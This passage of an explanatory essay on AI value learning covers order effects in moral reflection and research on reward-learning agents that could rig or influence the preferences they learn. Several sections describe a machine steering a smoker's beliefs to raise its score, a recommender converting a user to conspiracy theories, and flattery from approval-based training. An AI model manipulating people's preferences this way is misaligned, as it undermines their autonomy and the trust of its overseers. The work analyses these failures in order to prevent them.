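In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, an interviewer asks people what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice. A sample question is how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Many people would answer a direct question with a slogan from one side or the other. When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they may mention kindness or support, which people on both sides can recognise. In the smoker's case, the method might distinguish being well enough to run about with her son from the relief of lighting up. It might also show that she values her evening break as time with friends,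 which she could still have without smoking.

That would be progress, and it doesn't depend on predicting what a wildly different version of her would want. But it requires a theory of what counts as a value, which involves normative assumptions. If only criteria that are part of living well count, we need to know whether the pleasure of smoking is part of her living well, which is close to the original question. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Their requirement that each new value improve on an old one comes closest to describing reflection, because a change must correct an error or omission that the person can recognise. But the requirement applies to one step at a time, and two sequences of real improvements could still lead her to different values.

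## When the order of reflection changes the result

If the smoker visits a cancer ward and later hears a good argument for living as one pleases, she may give up cigarettes for good. If she hears the argument first, she may feel sorry for the patients but go on smoking with a clear conscience.

Reflection is path dependent when its outcome varies with its order, with accidents or with outside influences. The earlier formula, preference = F(D), then has to become

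preference = F(D, s)

where D is still the proxy data and s is the path of reflection. F is path dependent if the specification allows at least two paths, s and t, for which F(D, s) and F(D, t) are different rankings. A blow to the head doesn't count, because no sensible specification allows it. A designer could abolish path dependence on paper by allowing only one timetable, with the ward on Monday and the argument on Thursday. The process would then have a single result, but the designer would owe the smoker a reason for not choosing the reverse.

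### Caring about how things came about

People also use the phrase "path-dependent values" for preferences about the past. Imagine two towns that are now identical, including their documents. In one, a man inherited his house from a grandfather who bought it. In the other, the grandfather stole it and forged the deeds. Someone who thinks that only the first man is the rightful owner ranks whole histories, not just the states they end in. This preference may be settled, so that no order of arguments would change it, and a utility function can represent it by assigning numbers to histories.

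A machine can also misread preferences of this kind. Societies track ownership in present-day records, so a machine that learns from examples may conclude that the owner is whoever the land registry names. It would then treat forging an entry as just as good as buying the house. This is a mistake about what the preference ranks, whereas path dependence concerns which preference a person ends up with.

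Suppose a student can't decide between two colleges, so he tosses a coin. At one college he would meet and marry a man, and at the other he would meet and marry a woman. Once married, he would strongly prefer his spouse to the other person. When he tosses the coin, both are strangers and he has no preference between them, so it makes little sense to ask which college better satisfies his romantic preferences. His later preference is a result of his history, though it need not be a preference about that history.

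### Two arguments, two verdicts

Suppose the smoker starts the week with a confidence of 0.5 in the principle that health should come before daily pleasures. Argument A, which is what she learns on the ward, adds 0.3 to her confidence unless her confidence is already below 0.5. Argument B, the case for living as one pleases, subtracts 0.3 unless her confidence is already above 0.5.

| Order | At the start | After the first argument | After the second |
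|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

She accepts no false premise, makes no logical error and follows her own rule in both orders. The two exceptions in the rule are fairly realistic. Someone who has just sat with dying patients will look hard for the flaw in an argument for pleasure, and someone who has decided that her life is hers to use as she likes may see a visit to the ward as an attempt to frighten her. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. Beliefs polarize when both of them study the same mixed evidence and each becomes more confident in his original view.

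Arguably, the smoker's rule is itself the error. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* discusses the principle that the order in which people acquire evidence should not influence what it is reasonable for them to believe. Updating by the standard rules of probability satisfies this principle. If A multiplies someone's odds by four and B divides them by four, she moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after one argument, as in the table, but the other argument brings her back to 0.5. The smoker's rule violates the principle. So if A and B are evidence about something, such as which life would suit the smoker, 0.8 and 0.2 cannot both be reasonable, although no single step went wrong. On the construction reading, A and B are not evidence of anything, and it is unclear why the principle should apply to her.

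Order can also matter under reasonable rules. Gardiner argues that conciliatory views of disagreement, as philosophers typically understand them, violate the principle. These views ask people to move towards the opinions of their equals. Suppose the smoker starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway towards the opinion of an equally sensible friend. If she talks to a friend at 0.9 and then one at 0.1, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. If she talks to them in the reverse order, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6.

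### The objection to extrapolation

Yudkowsky wrote that he could regard his present values as an approximation of the morality he would have if he heard all the arguments, to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent. A reader replied that there was no reason to expect coherence, even for one person, because evolution left people with a jumble of motives that is little like the axioms of arithmetic. The arguments a person came to trust might depend on the order in which she heard them or on her mood at the time, and when two of her motives conflict, which one prevails might depend on whether she has just had a cup of coffee.

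The reader then asked what to do if reflection has several basins of attraction, or none. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end. The smoker's rule has two, and when she is on the boundary between them, a single argument is enough to move her into one or the other. A rule without either exception has none if she hears A and B alternately forever, because her confidence keeps switching between 0.5 and 0.8.

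This is a serious possible objection to coherent extrapolated volition, though it has not been demonstrated. Coffee is known to affect how people argue, but the objection also requires that such small differences grow or at least persist, which is partly an empirical question.

### Experiments on philosophers

Moral philosophers are a natural group to test because they reflect on principles for a living. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that until the early 2010s experimenters had studied almost only people without philosophical training, so defenders of philosophical method could say that experts would do better.

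Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that about 280 philosophers with a master's degree or doctorate took part. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man into its path. People who see Switch first tend to approve of the diversion and condemn the shove, but those who see Push first often judge the diversion as harshly as the shove. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'.

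More surprisingly, order also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman also ordered a second pair of dilemmas to shift answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. All of the philosophers had read every scenario before being asked about the doctrine. Apparently, the order influenced how some of them judged the cases, and they then picked a principle to match.

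Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral point of 4. Order shifted ratings of Switch by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for Push and 0.31 for Drop. Because the shift was larger for Switch than for the other cases, order also changed how many people gave both cases the same rating.

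| Who rated the two cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, since that comparison includes only 99 of them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that ethicists were steadier, and philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable opinion on these issues were no steadier either. The comparison between philosophers and other academics was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference.

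Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants did (a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49). The extra thought changed their answers, since only 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order.

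Wording had an even stronger influence. In a second task, participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some disaster victims and a gamble that would save either all of them or none. On the first question, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned how many would die, compared with 32% when they mentioned how many would be saved. The second question used the opposite wording, but answers moved towards those the first wording had produced.

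The evidence for the finding about principles was weaker. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original finding. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of the earlier research, too few for a proper comparison. There was still a related effect, in which 22% of philosophers who had seen Push called face-to-face harm morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 32% of those who had seen Drop.

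Other researchers have found that people without philosophical training also approve of Switch less after considering Push. The effect on particular judgements therefore looks reliable, but it is uncertain whether order also affects philosophers' principles.

### From minutes to years

At least one participant in five would have given a different answer on whether Push and Switch are equivalent if the order had been reversed. That is the minimum needed to produce the shift from 24% to 45%, and the true share could be larger because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The other participants may have given the same answer in either order.

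Some of the shift might also be learning. Reading Push first could make people notice that somebody also dies in Switch who would otherwise have lived, and they could then reasonably judge Switch more severely. Schwitzgebel doubts that experts learned anything from cases they had known for years, but the possibility of learning means that an order effect is not automatically a mistake.

The main difficulty is that the effects may not last. Critics of the experiments doubt that one questionnaire changes a philosopher's views for long, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He claims that the opinions are unstable, so they lean one way on one occasion and another way on the next. But this instability doesn't show that the order of reflection changes where an opinion finally settles. If the smoker's confidence only varies with her latest conversation, long reflection may average out the variation. For her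 to settle permanently at 0.8 or 0.2, some mechanism must make her early verdict resistant to later arguments.

Order effects could last if they change which principles people adopt. Cushman and Greene describe moral thinking as a tug-of-war between intuitions and principles that moves people towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which the two fit together. If the order in which someone considers cases leads her to adopt a principle, she may then use it to judge many later cases. The 2012 result about double effect is therefore the most relevant to long reflection, but it is also the one that failed to replicate.

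There is a little evidence about order effects over longer periods. In the discussion under Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka suggested that philosophers' intuitions about one family of trolley cases might be an artefact of which case was published first. When he showed students the cases in a different order and asked for a show of hands, most of those who gave an opinion judged the usually accepted act impermissible. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at whether the order of cases in published papers correlated with the papers' conclusions, and had noticed no strong relationship. These informal checks can't settle much. A proper test would randomly assign students to encounter the same arguments in different orders over several years, then question them a decade later.

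### Which kinds of dependence matter

The order of reflection does no harm if every order leads to the same final answer, unless the person acts before reaching it. For example, the smoker who multiplies her odds by four and divides them by four will be at 0.5 by Friday whichever she does first, but on Tuesday she may be at 0.8 or 0.2, so the order could affect a decision she makes then.

In other cases, the two orders initially leave her with different levels of confidence, but further reflection brings them together. Suppose that each month of thought after hearing both arguments halves the distance between her confidence and 0.5. A gap of 0.6 between the two orders would shrink to 0.3 after one month and 0.15 after two. With enough time, the order would stop mattering. If each halving took thirty years, reflection could still remove the effect of order in theory, but she would die before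 it did.

Under her original rule, more reflection doesn't help. At 0.8, hearing B again has no effect, and hearing A again can only make her surer. The same is true at 0.2 with A and B swapped. Both results are stable, and an observer who saw only one would see a woman who had considered the arguments on both sides and reached a settled view. New evidence may not bring the two versions of her together either, since *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* proves that even ideally rational agents can move further apart while they receive the same endless stream of evidence.

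Telling her about the order effect might help. If she is at 0.8 and learns that a different Monday would have left her at 0.2, she might be disturbed and weigh both arguments again from the beginning. When a reader asked whether such a warning would make the philosophers' answers more stable, Schwitzgebel said it could plausibly reduce the effect, but could also amplify it by strengthening their wish to appear consistent. He added that their answers might stabilise in the wrong place. No experiment has yet established which kind of dependence long human reflection has, and the kind may well vary by question.

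### What to do with several stable ends

Suppose that the smoker's rule is right and both ends are stable. A helper is considering two measures. Offering her nicotine patches is worth 10 if health should come first and −1 if it shouldn't. Throwing out her cigarettes is worth 10 if health should come first and −10 if it shouldn't. We can calculate the value of each measure at either end, and at the midpoint between them, by weighting these figures by her confidence that health should come first. At a confidence of 0.2, for instance, the patches are worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

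| Measure | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.2 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer patches | +7.8 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| Throw out the cigarettes | +6 | −6 | 0 |

The simplest response is to accept plurality, the view that each endpoint of reflection is a legitimate answer and the smoker should live by whichever one she reaches. This view is natural for the student and his two possible marriages, but it suits the smoker less well. If she reaches 0.8, she will want the cigarettes gone and will think that the other version of her threw her health away, while that other version would be outraged if someone took them away. Plurality also gives no advice to a helper who has to act before she has reflected or decide what she hears first.

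Yudkowsky answered the objection by saying that a machine should act where the extrapolation is coherent and refrain where it isn't. In the table, both ends favour the patches, so the helper offers them and leaves the cigarettes alone. This response is more useful than it first appears, because the ends can agree about a measure while disagreeing about the principle. But the more paths there are, the less their ends agree on. If there is a third path, on which she hears everything during a craving and ends at 0.05, the patches are worth 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 from there, and the helper may no longer offer even those. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves her buying a packet most evenings, which is much closer to what she would choose at 0.2 than at 0.8.

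Averaging over the ends avoids this paralysis, since one dissenting path no longer rules out every action. With equal weights, her confidence comes out at 0.5, where it was before she started. That may be a fair summary of two equally strong arguments, but she wouldn't hold that view at either end. The bigger problem is that the result depends on the weights. If nine in ten paths begin with the ward, the average is 0.74 and throwing out the cigarettes is worth 4.8. If nine in ten begin with the argument for pleasure, the average is 0.26 and the same act is worth −4.8. Nobody has a neutral way of counting paths, so whoever lists them largely determines the result.

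The remaining option is to let her choose the process, using her meta-preferences. She might want to hear the best case against her habit first, which leads to 0.8, or the best defence of it first, which leads to 0.2. Or she might want to suspend judgement until she has heard both. Then neither exception in her rule applies, the two arguments cancel, and she finishes at 0.5 in either order. A preference about history can legitimately count here, because she may care how she formed her opinions as well as what they are.

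Which order she prefers depends on when she is asked. At 0.8 she may say that everyone should see a ward before listening to clever talk about pleasure, and at 0.2 that nobody can think straight after seeing one. Each version of her would then endorse the order that led to her view. A meta-preference carries more weight if she holds it at the start and would still hold it after either order, and the wish to hear both sides before deciding could pass that test. A related but cautious approach is to start with changes that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and leave the less reversible ones until later. Sleep may remove some accidents of mood, but it doesn't settle whether she should visit the ward first.

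Suspending judgement is also much easier with two arguments than with many. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and some arguments make no sense until she has accepted or rejected others. She will therefore have to form opinions along the way, and whoever chooses the order, whether a friend, a tobacco company or a machine trying to help, will influence those opinions. She can still decide beforehand how she wants to be treated under each conclusion she might reach.

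## When the learner can change the preference it is learning

A machine that serves the smoker's preference while still learning it can score higher by influencing what she comes to prefer, whereas a friend may not care which opinion she reaches. Suppose the machine decides whether she visits the cancer ward before or after hearing the argument for pleasure. It scores 10 if she turns out to prefer smoking, because ordering cigarettes is easy, and 1 if she turns out to prefer quitting, because quitting is hard. It treats her final confidence that health should come first as the probability that she prefers quitting. If she visits the ward first, her confidence ends at 0.8, and the machine's expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. If she hears the argument first, her confidence ends at 0.2, and the expected score is 8.2. The machine can therefore gain 5.4 by choosing the order, without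 telling her anything false.

The machine has an incentive to deceive her even if nobody programs it to, because its score depends on whichever preference it has learned by the end.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, put this problem in mathematical form. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, and a reward function gives each complete history a number. A reward-learning process takes a complete history h and returns a probability P(R | h) for each candidate reward function R. An agent that learns and acts at the same time then values a policy at

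V = Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The policy affects this total in two ways, because it changes both what happens and which reward function the agent uses to score it.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. It is uninfluenceable if learning consists only of finding out facts about the environment. In that case, each possible environment μ has its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent's opinion after a history is the average over the environments it still considers possible:

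P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

When the person's reward function is a fixed fact, the agent's actions can affect how much it learns about that function but can't change the function itself. Shah had this kind of learning in mind when he denied that a machine would have any reason to use heroin to rig its evidence.

In the paper's running example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. Success is worth 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. The type of learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

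| What the child believes | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

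If the parents agree, asking either one tells the child which career is right, but if the child knows they will give different answers, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

When the answers are independent, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot shift the average result by choosing whom to ask. But in one possible world, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father shows that medicine must be the right career in it. These conclusions contradict each other, so the child cannot be finding out a fact about the world.

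Influence can do damage even without rigging. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for white's victory, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses the switch earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, a machine could let the smoker hear the case for pleasure when the shop is open and the case for health when it is shut. Each conclusion would be as likely as before, but she would tend to reach whichever was easier to satisfy.

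### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging the agent's final opinions over all histories gives the average over environments, and the agent does not choose its environment. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, although it may require a larger set of possible environments. An optimal agent would behave the same way under both.

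The proof starts from the average reward function before the agent has done anything. Each observation shifts this average, and unriggability guarantees that the possible shifts after any given action average to zero. The proof then assigns each environment a reward function equal to the starting average plus all the shifts that the environment would produce, including those for actions the agent never takes. Once the agent has taken one course of action, the shifts from the others are unknown and average to zero, so the agent's average reward function is the same as it would have been under the original process.

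We can check this for the child with independent answers. Let B and D be the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The starting average is ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½(B − D), and hearing "doctor" subtracts it.

| What the parents would say | Reward function assigned to that world | Value when B = 10 and D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker | 3/2 B − ½D | 14.5 |
| They disagree | ½B + ½D | 5.5 |
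| Both say doctor | 3/2 D − ½B | −3.5 |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother knows that the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average over his two possible answers is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10, which matches the banker's reward function. If the mother says "doctor" instead, the average is (−3.5 + 5.5)/2 = 1, which matches the doctor's.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because the new process leads to the same behaviour, so the chess agent would still press the switch. The construction may also need environments that cannot exist. In one version of the example, the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and then both answers become visible. The proof then has to supplement the four possible worlds with twelve impossible ones, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Uninfluenceable learning is therefore a safeguard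 only if the designer believes the environments could exist and the facts in them are worth learning.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to take actions that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces both reward functions by 1. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, and that relabelling the reward functions can turn any riggable process into one where the optimal agent does.

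### Learning what the person would have said

The remedy in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is to learn what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Imagine telling a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. It cannot change what the envelope says. If we tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if we tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if we had never switched it on, forging a note gains it nothing. Formally,

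P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default, but not on what the agent actually does. This makes the process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker reward function gives 10 for collecting the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each reward function a probability of one half. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The scores below are for the best policies the agents learned by trial and error.

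| What the agent expects | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Agent with the counterfactual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, either equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

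When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, its reward function gives half weight to banker, so it can take the money and count half of 10 as reward. When the mother would say banker, it goes to ask her even though it already knows her answer, because its reward function changes only when she actually answers. The agent with the remedy goes straight to the money. The grid is simple enough to work out these results by hand, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

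A machine using this remedy could serve the preference the smoker would have expressed after a year if the machine had stayed off. It could still make sure she heard the argument for pleasure first, but her resulting enthusiasm for cigarettes would not change its target. It would also have no reason to avoid asking her an awkward question.

The default still determines whose answer counts. If the default on the grid were to walk to the father, the correct career in the first row would be medicine. For the smoker, a year without the machine might include nicotine cravings, tobacco advertising and colleagues who invite her out for a cigarette. The remedy prevents the machine from exploiting its own influence on her, but it doesn't correct for these other influences.

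It can also miss changes that she would welcome. Suppose she asks the machine to arrange a lung test, sees the result and decides to quit. The machine would keep acting on the preferences she would have had without the test, even if she thanked it for changing her mind. A designer could include the test in the default, but would have to decide in advance which kinds of help should be allowed to change her preference. The machine also has to predict what she would have said, which requires a model of how she forms and expresses her opinions.

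Protecting the learning process does not necessarily protect the person. A machine whose fixed goal is to hear her say she is content has nothing left to learn, so it cannot rig the learning, but it can still coach or drug her. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

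### Making the machine indifferent

The earlier *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) begins with a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which says that no action may change the agent's expected probability that a given set of values is correct. This is close to unriggability and has the same weakness. Suppose an agent is evenly divided on whether cakes or deaths are good. It can produce three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before acting. If it learns nothing more, it will produce three of the easier one and expect a value of 1.5, since there is an even chance that the easier one is good. If it is told that the harder one is good, it will produce one and expect a value of 1. It therefore prefers not to be told, although being told would leave the expected probability of both values at one half. Armstrong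 proposed requiring the condition to hold given any fact, but he did not know how to build an agent that satisfied this stronger condition.

He therefore proposed compensating the agent for changes in its values. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, he imagines someone who gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks that a pound does a tenth as much good at another. If he wants her to switch, he can give £9 a day to the first charity himself, and by her own standards she loses nothing. A machine can receive its compensation directly in utility. When its utility function changes from u to v, its new total is

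v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

Here E(v | change) is what the learner expects to achieve by the new standard if the change happens, and E(u | no change) is what it would have expected to achieve by the old standard without the change. To give "no change" a clear meaning, Armstrong sends the instruction through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

Suppose the machine supplies the smoker with cigarettes and expects to score 10. If she asks for help to quit, it will adopt that goal and expect to score 1. Its expected total after the change is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, so it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging her request. The added terms, −1 and +10, are constants, so they don't affect its later choices. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues only its old goal before the change and only its new goal afterwards.

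Unlike the counterfactual remedy, which fixes what the machine is trying to learn, indifference lets her requests change the machine's goal but removes its incentive to influence them. Indifference is useful when nobody can define the fixed target. A commenter wondered why a machine learning about a true utility function would have any incentive to interfere with the evidence. Another replied that the incentive disappears only if the machine believes it cannot affect whatever the designers have defined as true, and that defining this safely is very difficult. It is much easier to point to an input field that the programmers control and use indifference to remove the machine's incentive to influence what they type.

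Indifference also causes problems. If the machine predicts on Thursday that the smoker will ask for help to quit on Friday, it might throw away her nicotine patches to make slightly more room for cigarettes. Armstrong admits that such an agent would sacrifice anything that may matter under its later goals for a tiny gain under its current ones. The agent also has no incentive to learn her values, so designers would have to add one, which would disrupt its indifference.

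Another commenter objected that the machine would accept changes made by a saboteur. Armstrong answered that it would resist every change except those from approved sources, such as certain conversations with certain people. Somebody still has to approve the sources, which means choosing between the smoker's preferences at breakfast and at the shop counter.

### When the person's preference changes

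The machine in these examples may be wrong about what the smoker wants, and its arguments may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving the person a changeable cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions affect both θ and the outside world. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good by one of her reward functions and bad by another.

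In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommendation system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He now rates this at −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at 100. Over three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment will convert him. Before conversion, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterwards he would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not determine which Bob is right. If the system offered piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be identical, but many people would side with the later Bob.

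They compare eight objectives for a machine that can change the person it serves.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Justifies any influence that wins her over |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in her early views, or leads her into a life she comes to dislike |
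| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Requires someone to choose that version |
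| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

A machine that serves someone's original wishes can still have a reason to change them, though this failure of initial reward is the least obvious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. A machine serving this wish would encourage him to become one, although he would then dislike the life and rate each further step at −10. Some existing systems have objectives like those in the table. Recommendation systems trained on clicks are close to real-time reward, and language models trained on people's judgements of finished answers are close to final reward, which may explain some of their flattery. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, and they acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifications.

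Shortening the period over which a machine plans is not a reliable solution. Suppose persuading the smoker to enjoy smoking without guilt lowers the machine's score by 30 in the first week, because she is annoyed, and then raises it by 5 a week. The result is a net loss after a month but a net gain after a year, so a short horizon would protect her. But clickbait raises satisfaction immediately and loses people's trust later, so a machine that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

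ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. If the smoker's reflection could end only at 0.8 or 0.2, offering patches would pass and throwing out her cigarettes would fail. A version of her who heard everything during a craving could make even the patches fail. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

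### Designing for legitimate change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a standard which inaction always meets will usually recommend inaction. They also think that machines cannot avoid shaping preferences, because people form preferences by interacting with the things around them. They therefore make the course of a person's preferences part of what designers should control. The machine aims at her wellbeing over the whole course, within five limits:

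- Her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not come into too much conflict with one another.
- At the end, she should not strongly regret how things went.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Her factual errors should not, on average, grow.
- The less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

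Together, these limits rule out many bad kinds of influence. Under them, a machine could not turn the smoker against quitting by convincing her that cigarettes are harmless, even if she was grateful afterwards. Her approval is weak evidence on its own, like that of the graduates of the tobacco company's course.

The limit on influence also restricts the size of a change regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Suppose the smoker's confidence that health should come first would stay at 0.5 under the baseline, but one order of the arguments raises it to 0.8 and the other lowers it to 0.2. Both changes are 0.3, so a limit of 0.2 forbids both and a limit of 0.4 allows both.

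The formula has another gap because it compares only her expected preferences under the two policies. If the machine tossed a coin to decide which argument she heard first, her expected confidence would still be 0.5. The formula would then show no influence, even though she would always end up at 0.8 or 0.2. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average would catch this case. Unriggable learning has a similar weakness.

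The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does in the counterfactual remedy. Kanwal and Tran suggest that, for an educational system, a human tutor might be a better baseline than no intervention. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing course includes serious harm, such as addiction. The designer has to decide how much of the smoker's present course to treat as her own and how much as damage.

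### Influence and manipulation

Suppose a machine arranges for the smoker to visit the ward first, expecting this to make her quit, and doesn't tell her why. Armstrong and colleagues would ask whether the visit changes the goal the machine is learning. If the machine already has a fixed goal of helping her quit, it is not rigging the learning process. Carroll and colleagues would count the visit as influence if it changes how her preferences develop compared with inaction, but they don't treat all influence as wrong. Their ParetoUD test would allow the visit only if every version of her rated it at least as highly as being left alone. Kanwal and Tran would consider how much and how fast the visit changes her preferences, whether it misleads her, and whether she endorses it later.

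*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. The secret plan is manipulation under this definition, even if quitting is good for her and she later approves. The definition has the advantage of not needing a baseline. But if the machine openly explained its plan, the same visit would no longer count as manipulation, however strongly it affected her. Openness may also be hard to achieve when the incentive comes from the scoring rule, because the designers may not know that the rule favours one order over the other.

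*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks instead at what caused a preference to change. It suggests that a machine should follow changes that come from well-formed deliberation and use methods that resist noise when answers merely fluctuate. This helps separate a considered change of mind from a careless answer. But the smoker considers both arguments in either order, so deliberation alone does not show whether 0.8 or 0.2 is the legitimate result.

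People also disagree about how much influence they want AI to have. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction. These objections do not rule out influence that somebody has asked for. On Sunday, the smoker might ask the machine to show her the ward first because she wants to become someone who doesn't smoke. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent this request because its reward functions do not evaluate changes from one reward function to another. They suggest that letting reward functions evaluate such changes could capture legitimacy and personal autonomy more clearly.

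## What updateless decision theory says

If the smoker asks on Sunday to see the cancer ward first, she is deciding for her Thursday self. Updateless decision theory (UDT) extends this to every choice. Under UDT, she should do whatever she would have committed to if she had thought about it before learning anything relevant, even though she never did. The theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, and Wei Dai published the first version that August. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, his post did not yet use the name.

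### Counterfactual mugging

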